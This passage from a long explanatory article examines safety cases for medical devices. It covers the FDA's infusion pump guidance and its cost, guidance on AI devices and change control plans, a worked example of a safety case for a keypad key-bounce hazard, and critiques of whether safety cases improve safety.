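The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that makers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but that the FDA cleared more pumps and makers withdrew fewer applications. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results suggest that safety cases helped makers and reviewers to understand each other, but the FDA gives no figures for them. The FDA was also meeting makers earlier, and from November 2011 it inspected all 20 companies then registered as making pumps. Either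 of these steps may also have improved the applications. The pilot did not measure whether the pumps were safer.

The FDA issued the final guidance on 2 December 2014. The agency had dropped the plan for a binding rule and appeared to soften its demand for clinical studies, as The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) noted. A maker should still run a clinical study if tests under simulated conditions cannot support the argument, for example because the technology is new. The FDA must approve any such study before it begins.

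### What goes into the case

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) uses the same three elements as British practice: claim, argument and evidence. The top claim concerns the pump's safety for particular users in particular conditions. The maker divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with a test result or other evidence. The maker should also explain why the evidence is good enough and why it chose each pass mark.

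The FDA treats the pump, its tubing, the drug container, any connected network, the patient, the user and the surroundings as one system, and the maker has to consider all of it. The safety case should show that the maker has dealt with the causes of four hazards in that system.

| System hazard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Infusion delivery error | The right drug, but too much, too little, too late, or in the wrong patient or place |
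| Incorrect therapy | The wrong drug |
| Biological or chemical contamination | Contact with a harmful substance, or an unexpected reaction to an intended one |
| Traumatic injury | Burns, cuts, electric shock, or air entering the bloodstream |

To find the causes, makers look for hazardous situations from eight sources. The FDA gives examples of each and warns makers to look for others that apply to their own design.

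| Source | One of the FDA's examples |
|---|---|
| Operational | A kinked tube blocks the flow |
| Environmental | A mobile phone interferes with the pump |
| Electrical | The battery runs down |
| Hardware | The pump loses its wireless signal |
| Software | The pump loads the wrong drug library |
| Mechanical | A key sticks and enters the wrong dose |
| Biological and chemical | The drug loses strength by clinging to the pump's materials |
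| Use | So many warnings appear that the nurse ignores them |

Safeguards can also create hazards. An alarm might sound too late, or a device that stops the flow to prevent an overdose might deprive the patient of a drug that keeps the heart working. The maker should therefore analyse what happens when each safeguard acts wrongly, and justify relying on an alarm at all. If the maker knows of an unfixed software fault, it should search the rest of the code for the same mistake and explain why the fault cannot cause harm.

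The FDA added several recommendations based on its experience of reviewing safety cases. One is a separate "confidence case", in which the maker argues that its search for hazards was complete and accurate. The kettle diagram lacked such an argument. Another is a traceability analysis, which links every hazardous situation to at least one control and shows that each control works in the final design. Traceability alone is not enough, as the missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line showed.

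The FDA does not prescribe a format for the safety case, and it encourages makers to discuss the case with its staff before applying. Its reviewers compare the argument with reports about pumps already in use. If a maker argues that nurses will always notice a low-battery warning, but hospitals keep reporting pumps that stopped because nobody noticed the warning, the reviewer has a reason to reject the argument. The maker should keep the case up to date throughout the pump's life.

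The guidance sets no limit for acceptable risk and has no equivalent of the ALARP test. A maker only has to show that it has controlled each hazard adequately. The next section gives an example of such an argument for one pump hazard.

The FDA can inspect the factory before clearing a pump, and may withhold clearance if it finds serious failings in quality control. This lets it check the manufacturer without relying on the documents. Hospitals get much less from the process, because the FDA protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the safety case as it does in any 510(k). Under DCB0129, by contrast, an English hospital is entitled to the maker's safety case report.

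### How much work is it?

American agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget before they ask companies for new information, and must estimate how long it will take to provide. In 2010 the FDA estimated 56 hours, one for each hazard in its draft guidance. After an objection it doubled the estimate to 112 hours, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014). At $65 an hour, that came to $7,280 for each safety case.

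The industry's estimates were much higher. One respondent put the work at 560 hours for an experienced team. Another surveyed manufacturers informally and got an average of 12.83 months of one person's time, with a maximum of 36. The table applies the FDA's hourly rate to all the estimates and assumes 160 working hours in a month.

| Estimate | Hours per case | Cost at $65 an hour |
|---|---|---|
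| FDA, 2010 | 56 | $3,640 |
| FDA, 2014 | 112 | $7,280 |
| Experienced team | 560 | $36,400 |
| Average in the survey | About 2,050 | About $133,000 |

The FDA replied that most of the extra hours went to finding and controlling hazards, which makers already had to do under its design rules. It also declined to use the survey because nobody had said how many hours were in a month. It is fair to count only the additional work. But the FDA had asked for safety cases because makers were doing the existing work badly, so many of them would need extra hours to do it properly as well as to write it up. The hourly rate is also odd, because the FDA based it on the wages of marketing managers and lawyers, although engineers do most of this work.

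The FDA estimated a total of either 3,472 or 5,152 hours a year, because it used 31 safety cases a year in one part of its statement and 46 in another. It planned no extra reviewers. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017) explains that the agency stopped seeking separate approval to collect safety cases that year because its estimate for 510(k)s already included the hours. The FDA still recommended that makers submit a safety case.

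### A recommendation that many call a requirement

The final guidance is not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. But many people describe the safety case as compulsory. Morgan Lewis's *FDA Preserves 510(k) Pathway, Announces Initial Modifications in Reform Program* (2011), written when the guidance was a draft, says that the FDA had "imposed" it and that makers found it a burdensome requirement. The FDA encouraged this reading by naming "additional requirements" for manufacturers as the first aim of its pump initiative.

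*Insulin Pump Software Certification* more accurately calls the safety case a "strongly suggested regulatory requirement". A maker that leaves it out must still persuade the same reviewers that its pump is as safe as the predicate, and those reviewers have said they would like the argument presented as a safety case. Few companies would risk a delay to make a point about the law. The Gray Sheet reports that Republican senators complained more generally that the FDA was using draft guidance to set policy. Their complaint has some force here because manufacturers were preparing safety cases for more than four years before the guidance was final.

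The guidance covers class II devices under one federal regulation on infusion pumps. These include ordinary hospital pumps, pumps that patients use to give themselves pain relief, many insulin pumps, and "infusion safety management software", which can be a product in its own right. A pump that forms part of a class III system goes through premarket approval instead. The FDA does not ask makers of these pumps for the same submission, but it says its hazard lists may still help them.

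### Software and insulin since 2014

The pump guidance was still in force in September 2026. In June 2023 the FDA replaced its general guidance on device software, which dated from 2005. The new version has two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. Besides the safety case, the FDA generally expects pump makers to provide the enhanced level, which includes more detail on software design and testing.

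Makers also have more help with writing a safety case. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, publishes the current reference for medical device safety cases, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), known as TIR38. *FDA Recognizes Standards for Medical Device Interoperability, Safety Assurance Cases* (Mulero, 2019) reports that TIR38 was the first standard on the subject that the FDA recognised. AAMI wanted safety cases because reviewers often faced thousands of pages of design documents with no summary of why the designers thought the product was safe. TIR38 treats the case as a detailed risk management report, which belongs in the file that makers already keep under ISO 14971. The 51-page technical report includes a hypothetical example and does not oblige anyone to write a safety case.

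TIR38 applies to medical devices generally, but the FDA's main request for safety cases still concerns pumps, and it doesn't cover all of them. In an automated insulin delivery system, software reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and instructs the pump to deliver it. In 2019 the FDA created separate regulations for this software and for pumps that take instructions from another device. The 2014 guidance does not formally cover either, because it applies only to pumps under the older regulation.

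These newer products have binding special controls, the kind of rule that the FDA planned in 2010 for all infusion pumps. Among other things, a pump's maker must show that the pump delivers insulin accurately and keeps the patient safe if it loses contact with the controller. The regulations specify what evidence is needed but do not require a safety case. A maker can still use one to organise that evidence, and arguably needs it more than the maker of an ordinary pump does, because the sensor, software and pump may come from three companies.

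### AI devices and changes approved in advance

The FDA does not generally expect safety cases for AI-enabled devices either. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks makers to describe the model and the data used to develop it, assess the risks, test performance in relevant patient groups and explain how they will monitor the device in use. All of this could serve as evidence in a safety case, but makers do not have to connect it in a single argument. They can also draw on a 2022 AAMI report about managing the risks of AI devices. TechNation reports that FDA staff helped write it and that the FDA has recognised it.

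The FDA's most distinctive tool for AI is the predetermined change control plan. A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward if it wants to retrain its model several times a year. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could authorise planned changes in advance. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

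- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it, and sets the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

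For instance, a company might sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from other makes of scanner. A new version must find at least 90% of the strokes in a test set kept separate from its training data, without raising more false alarms than the current version. If it passes, the company can release it and tell hospitals what has changed; otherwise, the old version stays in use. If the FDA has cleared the software only for adults, the company would need to submit a new application for a version for children.

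A new version can meet the plan's 90% target by luck. If the test set contains 200 strokes, a version passes by finding 180, and one whose true detection rate is only 88% has more than a one in five chance of doing so. The chance of a lucky pass rises if the company tries several versions on the same 200 strokes and releases the best one. The FDA therefore needs to examine the size of the test set and the rules for reusing it, as well as the 90% target.

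A safety case for the same software would cover much more.

| | Predetermined change control plan | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the maker make these changes without applying again? | Is the whole product safe enough for this use? |
| Scope | Specified future changes | All the hazards the maker can identify, including those in the first version |
| Main content | Changes, tests and pass marks | Claims, arguments and evidence |
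| After a change | The maker follows the plan and records the results | The maker revises the argument where the change affects it |

The plan would not explain, for example, why a doctor will notice a stroke that the software has missed. The company would deal with that elsewhere in its application, if at all. But unlike many safety cases, the plan commits the company to a decision rule before it knows the results, which makes a disappointing test harder to explain away. Haddon-Cave's worry about authors who look for evidence that their aircraft is safe applies less to a company that has already agreed what would count as failure.

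Congress also requires any other company that uses the stroke software as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise one company's unreviewed update could become the standard for the next company's device.

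## A safety case for one infusion-pump hazard, worked through

In August 2006 the maker of the Alaris SE infusion pump wrote to hospitals about key bounce, a fault that makes the pump register one key press as two. It could turn a rate of 4 millilitres an hour into 44, according to the FDA's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure*. The agency requested the seizure of faulty pumps at the company's site, but let hospitals keep theirs because removing them could have caused a shortage. In its notice, reproduced in *Human Error?*, the company warned that the error could seriously harm a patient if nobody noticed it when checking the settings.

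The example below shows how a manufacturer might argue that a new pump controls this hazard. The pump, its test results and the hospital are invented. A full safety case would have many more branches, for hazards such as air in the tube and electric shock.

### The claims and their evidence

The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for giving painkillers to adults on general hospital wards when trained nurses program it on the keypad. One claim beneath it is that the pump controls the causes of delivery errors. The claim for this branch, one level further down, is that a digit that registers twice will not lead to a harmful overdose. Three controls support this claim.

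| Control | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: the software ignores a second signal from the same key within 50 milliseconds | One press enters one digit | A machine pressed keys 29,956 times, on new and worn keypads, without a double entry |
| Hard limit: the drug library holds a maximum rate for each drug | The pump will not start above a safe rate | Engineers tried rates just below, at and just above the limit for every drug |
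| Confirmation screen: the pump shows the rate in large digits and waits | The nurse notices a wrong rate before starting the pump | In a mock ward, 45 of 50 nurses noticed a doubled digit that the testers had planted |

By the testing formula for software, the first result gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 press in 10,000 registers twice. The maker can then estimate the risk in a hospital whose nurses press the keys 600,000 times a year:

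- Doubled digits that get past the filter: up to 60 a year
- Left after the hard limit, if it stops nine in ten: 6
- Left after the confirmation screen, if nurses notice nine in ten: 0.6, or one overdose about every 20 months

The share of these errors that the limit catches depends on the drug. A limit of 10 millilitres an hour stops every single-digit whole number entered with its digit doubled, because the smallest result is 11. If the limit is 50, then 11, 22, 33 and 44 get through.

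One overdose every 20 months in a single hospital is hard to defend. The maker can improve the first figure with a short test. About three million presses without a double entry would bring it down to 1 in a million, and a machine pressing twice a second would finish in 17 days. But the test would not cover nurses who accidentally strike a key twice, so the maker keeps 60 a year as a cautious allowance for both causes.

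The traceability table links each cause to its controls and tests. All three causes come from the FDA's own hazard tables.

| Cause | Controls | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The filter fails to remove key bounce | Hard limit, screen | Switch the filter off and enter rates for every drug |
| The nurse strikes the key twice | Hard limit, screen | Mock ward study |
| A key sticks | Hard limit, screen, and a stuck-key check that the maker has yet to add | Jam each key; spill cleaning fluid on the keypad and repeat the machine presses |

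Filling in the table exposes two weaknesses. A stuck key may keep sending signals long after 50 milliseconds, so the pump needs a separate check for it. The filter also does not stop a nurse's accidental second strike, which might come 150 milliseconds after the first. The maker could lengthen the filter's window to 300 milliseconds, but the pump would then sometimes drop the second digit when a nurse meant to enter 44, and the patient would get 4. The maker therefore leaves the window unchanged and relies on the other two controls.

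### Is the list of causes complete?

The table covers only the causes that somebody has thought of, so the branch also needs a confidence argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that this be kept separate from the safety argument, because mixing the two makes both long and hard to check. They ask the safety case's author to give reasons to believe a step in the argument, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why those doubts are tolerable.

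The maker's reasons might be that its engineers worked through all the FDA's categories, searched complaints and recalls for similar pumps, and then asked nurses and repair technicians to make their own list, which added nothing new. ONS Voice reports a 2021 recall of 145,492 pump modules whose keys could stick or stop responding, after the manufacturer received 79 reports of keypads lifting when fluid got in. A team that had thought only about electrical bounce would have found the third row of the table in that recall.

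Nobody has seen this keypad after ten years of cleaning, so some doubt remains. The maker can argue that both controls, the limit and the screen, work whatever causes a digit to double, including causes nobody has identified.

Checking the possible entries digit by digit reveals another gap. If the second zero in 0.05 registers twice, the pump reads 0.005 and delivers a tenth of the dose. The branch is about overdoses, and an upper limit cannot catch an underdose. Such low rates are rare for adults, but they would matter if the hospital moved the pump to a newborn unit. The maker should add a lower limit or state that the case does not cover newborns.

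### A reviewer's objections

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with a gap in confidence: change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of argument, or collect more evidence. This branch needs several of them.

The reviewer might start with the multiplication, which assumes that the controls fail independently. All three run on the same processor, and the limit check and the screen read the rate from the same place in memory. If a software fault changes the number after the nurse confirms it, the limit check will have passed, and the nurse will have confirmed, a rate that the motor does not use. The signallers on the Cambrian Coast line were in a similar position when their screen showed speed limits that the main computer had lost. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009) point out in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* that arguments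 that are not independent support a claim less than they appear to.

The maker responds by adding a second, simpler processor that measures the motor's speed and stops the motor if the speed does not match the confirmed rate. The branch now includes a sub-claim that the pump delivers the rate shown on the screen, and a test in which engineers corrupt the stored rate.

The controls are also linked in a way that adding a processor won't fix. When a doubled digit gets past the limit, the resulting rate is plausible, so nurses are less likely to notice it. If they catch only half of these errors, the hospital can expect three overdoses a year instead of 0.6. The mock ward study should therefore include wrong rates that are below the limit.

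The library may also hold the wrong limit. Hospitals set these limits, and if a pharmacist types 100 instead of 10, the pump will accept 44 and still pass all the maker's tests. The maker has to narrow its sub-claim from "the pump will not start above a safe rate" to "the pump will not start above the limit in the installed library". It then needs another claim that the limit is right, which only the hospital can fully support, perhaps by having a second pharmacist check each entry. The maker can help by providing library software that flags unusual limits and an alarm for an out-of-date library. It must also put the second pharmacist's check in the instructions, because the hospital will probably never see the safety case.

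Nurses may also avoid the limits. They can override a soft limit, which only produces a warning, but not a hard one. On many designs, though, they could avoid both by programming the pump without the library. The FDA warns in its tables that staff who have to work around limits too often stop paying attention to them. Suppose nurses program a fifth of infusions without the library. Then 12 of the 60 doubled digits meet no limit, and about 5 of the other 48 get past one. That leaves 17 for the screen to catch instead of 6, and nearly triples the number of overdoses. The branch needs a new claim about how often nurses use the library, with pump logs from trial wards as evidence. If the logs show frequent workarounds, the hospital should correct the limits that cause them before blaming the nurses.

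The last objection concerns the 50 nurses. Drawing on earlier FDA guidance, Weinstock and Goodenough list ways a user study can mislead: the volunteers may be more capable, more motivated or more recently trained than ordinary users, they may want to please the sponsor, and the staff running the test may help them. Nurses in a mock ward may also suspect a trick. Even if these nurses were typical, five misses among only 50 nurses cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a true miss rate of nearly 20%, which would double the estimated overdoses. The maker could repeat the study with more nurses, chosen at random from several hospitals, who trained months earlier and face interruptions as they work. If they do much worse, the maker will have to redesign the screen or stop counting on it.

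### After a software update

A year later, nurses complain that the keypad is slow, and the maker cuts the filter's window from 50 milliseconds to 20. The change will probably need a new 510(k), so the maker has to revise the case.

| Part of the branch | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| Filter | The old evidence no longer applies; repeat the machine presses |
| Hard limit | The code is the same, but the tests used the old version; repeat them |
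| Confirmation screen | The study still applies if the screen and the way nurses enter rates have not changed |
| Motor check | Show that the new code cannot affect the second processor |
| List of causes | Look for new ones, such as worn keys that bounce for 30 milliseconds |

Weinstock and Goodenough expect a safety case to save time here because reviewers need to re-examine only the parts that a change affects. For this to work, the maker has to show which parts those are. If it decides too quickly that the limit check is unaffected, it may miss a fault introduced by the new keypad code.

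A larger update might let the hospital's prescribing system send the rate straight to the pump. Key bounce would no longer matter for those infusions, but the top claim refers to nurses using the keypad, so the maker would have to rewrite that claim and look for new hazards. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* describes one such hazard, software that could load outdated programming requests into Alaris pumps, which led to a recall in the most serious category.

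### What researchers found hard

Several research groups have built parts of safety cases for pumps. They used generic or hypothetical designs, sometimes to avoid revealing trade secrets, so their work does not show what the FDA would accept for a real product.

Weinstock and Goodenough set out to write a complete case for a generic pump but had the resources to cover only its programming, and even that would not fit legibly on a very large sheet of paper. One branch of the case covers key bounce. Its evidence consists of keypad design documents, test results and error logs that show few problems. The logs are the weakest evidence, because a new pump has none and nurses can record only the errors they discover. Weinstock and Goodenough warn reviewers that a history of few problems is only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control.

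Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, tried to get stronger evidence through mathematics. Three of them worked at the FDA. They modelled the software of a generic pump that lets patients give themselves extra pain relief, and used a tool that checks every state the model can reach. They started with 97 safety requirements:

- They proved that the model met 20, including an alarm when someone enters a rate outside the library's limits.
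- Another 23 needed a more detailed model.
- They could check 31 only on the finished software.
- The last 23 were too vague or depended on the pump's surroundings. One was that the pump should clearly show when the library is not in use, which matters for the objection about workarounds.

The group generated most of the program automatically from the model, but hand-wrote the code that passes button presses to it. They found that connecting the model to the outside world was the most error-prone part of the method. A doubled key signal would enter the pump through this handwritten code, so their proofs would not rule out key bounce.

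Researchers also disagree about how to organise a case. *Insulin Pump Software Certification* argues against building it around hazards, because nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete. Its template starts instead with claims that the requirements are right, that the pump meets them, and that it will stay safe in use. Weinstock and Goodenough prefer to start from hazards. In their example, a requirement says that an alarm should sound at least 10 minutes before the battery runs out. A pump can pass every test of this requirement without anyone asking whether 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to reach the pump. The 50-millisecond filter has the same problem, since it can work as specified and still let a nurse's double strike through. A case that starts from requirements also faces the completeness problem, because somebody still has to show that the requirements cover every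 hazard.

A better reason for the template is that it helps reviewers. If every manufacturer invents its own structure, FDA staff get little practice at finding subtle flaws, and manufacturers cannot predict what evidence will satisfy the FDA.

Hawkins and colleagues tried their confidence arguments on a hypothetical insulin pump and had trouble with definitions. They divided doses into those the patient had commanded and those the patient hadn't, then had to decide which group included a dose triggered by an attacker over Bluetooth. A doubled digit raises the same question, because the pump receives a command for 44 when the nurse asked for 4. They also conceded that arguing for confidence in every step of a large case may be impractical, and suggested starting with the steps that reduce risk most. In this section's invented pump, one of those steps is the hard limit, and the hospital sets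 its value.

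## Whether safety cases make systems safer

British industry has used safety cases since the 1950s, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because setting out the reasons for believing a system is safe seemed better than leaving those reasons unstated. Apart from case studies and anecdotes, they found no evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without. Regulators certify civil aircraft without safety cases, and very few of those aircraft crash.

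Habli and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Safety Cases* and warned that the method could face a "crisis of legitimacy". They work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to play down good evidence for it. They added that nobody has measured the benefit of most other safety activities either.

### What the industry studies found

Sujan and colleagues describe three studies of whole industries. Wilkinson adds a fourth in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to the American critic Nancy Leveson.

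| Industry | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British chemical plants | HSE's 2006 review of the COMAH regulations | No direct evidence that the regulations had reduced the risk of accidents |
| British railways | Evans's 2007 analysis of significant train accidents for the distance travelled | Accidents kept falling through privatisation |
| Oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand | A 2010 review of practice by Fitzgerald and colleagues | The industry still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach, despite faults in how companies used them |
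| British offshore oil and gas | A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra | Better identification and control of hazards, but mixed views on safety culture and cost |

The COMAH regulations may have worked despite HSE's result, because a review can easily miss a real effect on rare accidents. Sujan and colleagues thought it would be hard to argue that reviewing hazards could do anything but good, but they also mentioned that long safety reports may do harm by taking staff away from the daily running of the plant.

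The railway figures are hard to interpret because privatisation and safety cases arrived together in 1994. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped, but accidents would have kept falling either if privatisation had made the railways more dangerous and safety cases had made up for it, or if neither had made any difference.

The two oil and gas studies mostly record what people in the industry believed. Vectra did find a plausible way for safety cases to help. Some companies had never examined their operations in a structured way until they wrote one. That benefit would be largest for a company's first safety case, so the finding is weaker evidence that later revisions of a long one help.

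*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Rowanhill and Knight, 2017) looked at the question across industries in a year-long project for NASA, using over 50 written sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It identified seven benefits that people claim for safety cases, including more complete analysis, clearer responsibility, better organised information and more efficient certification. None of the seven is a reduction in accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that the interviewees were reporting on their own work and that few of the written sources were systematic studies.

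### Safety cases for hospital care

The NHS has tried safety cases for patient care as well as for software. Between 2011 and 2016, the Safer Clinical Systems programme asked teams of clinicians at nine hospital sites to write safety cases for particular parts of their work, such as prescribing on an acute ward or handing patients over to the night staff. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the programme through 143 interviews, more than 850 hours of observation and an analysis of the 13 safety cases the teams produced.

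The teams found hazards that people who had worked in the same hospital for years had missed. The typical safety case listed 22 hazards, and one listed 99 ways care could fail. But none of the 13 safety cases supported an unqualified claim that the care was safe, and none explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The teams could fix problems such as unclear responsibilities, but not staff shortages or incompatible computer systems, which sometimes even the hospital's board could not fix.

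Some teams used their safety cases to win attention and money from senior managers. One manager feared that money would go to "a wheel that has been made very squeaky" while worse risks went undocumented. Another compared hospitals to councils that wait for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing. A hazard that has already hurt someone usually takes priority over a predicted one, even if the predicted one is more dangerous.

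Liberati and colleagues could not tell whether patients became safer, partly because the data on care and its outcomes were poor. Statistical tests did not support some of the improvements teams claimed. No regulator read the programme's safety cases, so its results may not apply to a regime in which a regulator can stop work because of a bad case.

In *Changing the patient safety mindset*, Sujan and Habli (2023) responded that safety cases would still be a valuable addition to patient safety. Both declared in the editorial that they had worked on the programme. Sujan and colleagues had earlier suggested that hospitals use safety cases to explain their risks rather than to prove them acceptable. The team that reported 99 ways to fail did its job well by that standard.

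### Infusion pumps after 2014

The FDA's pilot did not measure whether safety cases made pumps safer, but recalls offer a rough guide. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) counted 70 recalls in the most serious category from 2001 to 2017. A fifth of them came in 2013, and the annual number then gradually declined.

The decline is what one would expect if the guidance had worked, but it did not last. Chen (2026), in *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*, a consultant's analysis of FDA records, gives these figures for the most serious category:

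| Year | 2014 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall records | 11 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 27 |

Chen's figures cannot simply be treated as a continuation of Gao's. About half of the 1,180 pump recalls in Chen's full set could not be matched to a classification, and the number of recalls depends heavily on how they are counted. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* gives only 10 pump recalls for 2020, perhaps because one fault can produce several records.

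The choice of starting year matters too. Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reports, citing an FDA official, that the most serious recalls across all medical devices rose by 232% between 2020 and 2025. Chen counts 27 pump recalls in each of those years, so pumps seem to have done much better than other devices. But pump recalls more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. Both comparisons begin after the FDA issued its final guidance, so neither can show what the guidance changed.

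Even a consistent count from before 2010 to the present would have several problems:

- **Old pumps stay in use.** In 2020 the manufacturer BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris pumps, a product line that hospitals had been using since long before 2014.
- **A recall can be a good sign.** A company that keeps its safety case up to date may find a fault sooner and recall the pump before anyone is hurt.
- **The FDA did several things at once.** Its inspections of pump makers, for example, began while companies were still learning to write safety cases.
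- **Many errors happen at the bedside.** *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in up to 60% of infusions, including failure to use the drug library.

Individual recalls can at least show that the guidance does not keep every serious fault off the market. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Duo* (2026) lists a 510(k) number from 2022 for ICU Medical's Plum Duo pump. RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo* (2025) records that the company recalled 1,701 of these pumps in April 2025 because one way of using the software might bypass the maximum-dose alert. The invented pump in the previous section depended on a similar limit. ICU Medical found the fault in its own testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pump's safety case had addressed it, because the FDA keeps such material confidential.

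Researchers could make a better comparison by following each pump model for its first five years on sale and counting recalls and serious injuries per 1,000 pumps in use. They could compare models cleared before 2010 with models cleared after 2014, and do the same for ventilators, whose makers had no such guidance. If the rate halved for pumps and stayed level for ventilators, the FDA's measures probably helped. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the inspections.

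### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster at a time when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases. She argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised the reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article.

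The main problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Haddon-Cave had given a similar warning after the loss of Nimrod XV230. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias as authors. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without this bias.

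Experiments on diagrams give the argument some support. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* thread pointed to 1970s experiments by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff on fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. When the researchers left out whole branches, people largely failed to notice how much was missing. A reader of the kettle diagram might overlook the descaling acid for the same reason. But the experiments tested only fault trees, and the contributor inferred that safety case diagrams have the same effect.

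Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime at HSE and later designed Australia's offshore regulator, accepts that the bias exists. His remedy is for the regulator to challenge every case rigorously. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer from the same bias (Ladkin, in *NYTimes*). Leveson had answered in the thread that people who follow a required process do not choose which facts to show the regulator.

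That answer works for a rule such as evacuating an airliner within 90 seconds. It works less well for the analyses of system failures that aircraft manufacturers submit, because their engineers must decide which failures are credible. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a related post, adds that some companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. Fixed rules can reduce confirmation bias where experience has shown what to check, but they do not help an engineer notice a danger that the rules left out.

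Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that the paper gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, so they cannot show that safety cases improved safety. Leveson's better comparison is with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases. Wilkinson replied that one navy operates a few similar classes of submarine, while dozens of companies operate platforms and rigs that differ widely. Detailed rules are easier to write for the submarines.

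### Wassyng on standards and acceptance

In 2010 Alan Wassyng and colleagues asked whether there was a case against safety cases. They argued, in Habli and colleagues' summary, that engineers might do better to develop and follow detailed standards for each kind of product. Wassyng's group also wanted stronger review and inspection, of the kind used in civil engineering.

Leveson asks whether regulators end up accepting safety cases because the arguments sound good. Safety cases are open to this objection because many industries lack clear criteria for accepting them.

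Regulators can respond by publishing criteria, as ONR does in its Safety Assessment Principles. They can also require less argument where the technology is familiar. The "McDermid Square", a chart in the Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard, calls for more extensive argument and more independent review as the problem and its solution become less familiar. A conventional pump could then mostly follow a standard, while the first pump to take instructions from an AI system would need a full argument. Wassyng's alternative is weakest for the AI-directed pump, because nobody has enough experience to write a good standard for it.

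Neither reply shows that reviewers can recognise a bad argument. Sujan and colleagues note that researchers have paid more attention to writing safety cases than to reviewing them. Some researchers have tried to quantify how much confidence an argument deserves. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give engineers trustworthy results. The techniques' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

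### Steinzor on regulators' resources

Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that the US petrochemical industry should not adopt the British regime because its regulator did not have the resources to run it. Leveson made the same point in 2014 with figures for offshore oil and gas:

| Country | Inspectors or auditors | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 100 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | About one for each rig | – |
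| United States | About 60 | 3,500 |

All of the Norwegian staff had a master's degree or equivalent training. The American figure works out at one inspector for every 58 installations, though many of those are small platforms with no permanent crew.

Wilkinson agrees that safety cases need a capable regulator, and complains that Leveson's paper gives this too little attention. That makes good regulation a condition for using safety cases, which is close to Steinzor's point. Defenders could also answer that 60 inspectors are too few to enforce detailed rules. Before Piper Alpha, British inspectors worked without safety cases and still missed the faults in the permit system. But checking a valve against a rule takes less time and expertise than judging an original argument about it, so a shortage of staff does more damage to a safety case regime than to one based on detailed rules.

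The problem could affect the FDA, which planned no extra reviewers when it began asking for safety cases. Craven reports that the agency cut jobs in 2025 and was hiring again by April 2026, when an official said a lack of staff was limiting its work on recalls. The official was not discussing applications for new pumps, so this is only indirect evidence about the review of safety cases.

Leveson also said that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedures and save money. Wilkinson replied that British companies had found the regime neither cheap nor easy, and that Cullen had recommended it because rules alone had not worked. Both accounts could be true, since a company's experience would depend on how hard its regulator challenged its safety case.

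### Why rare accidents make proof hard

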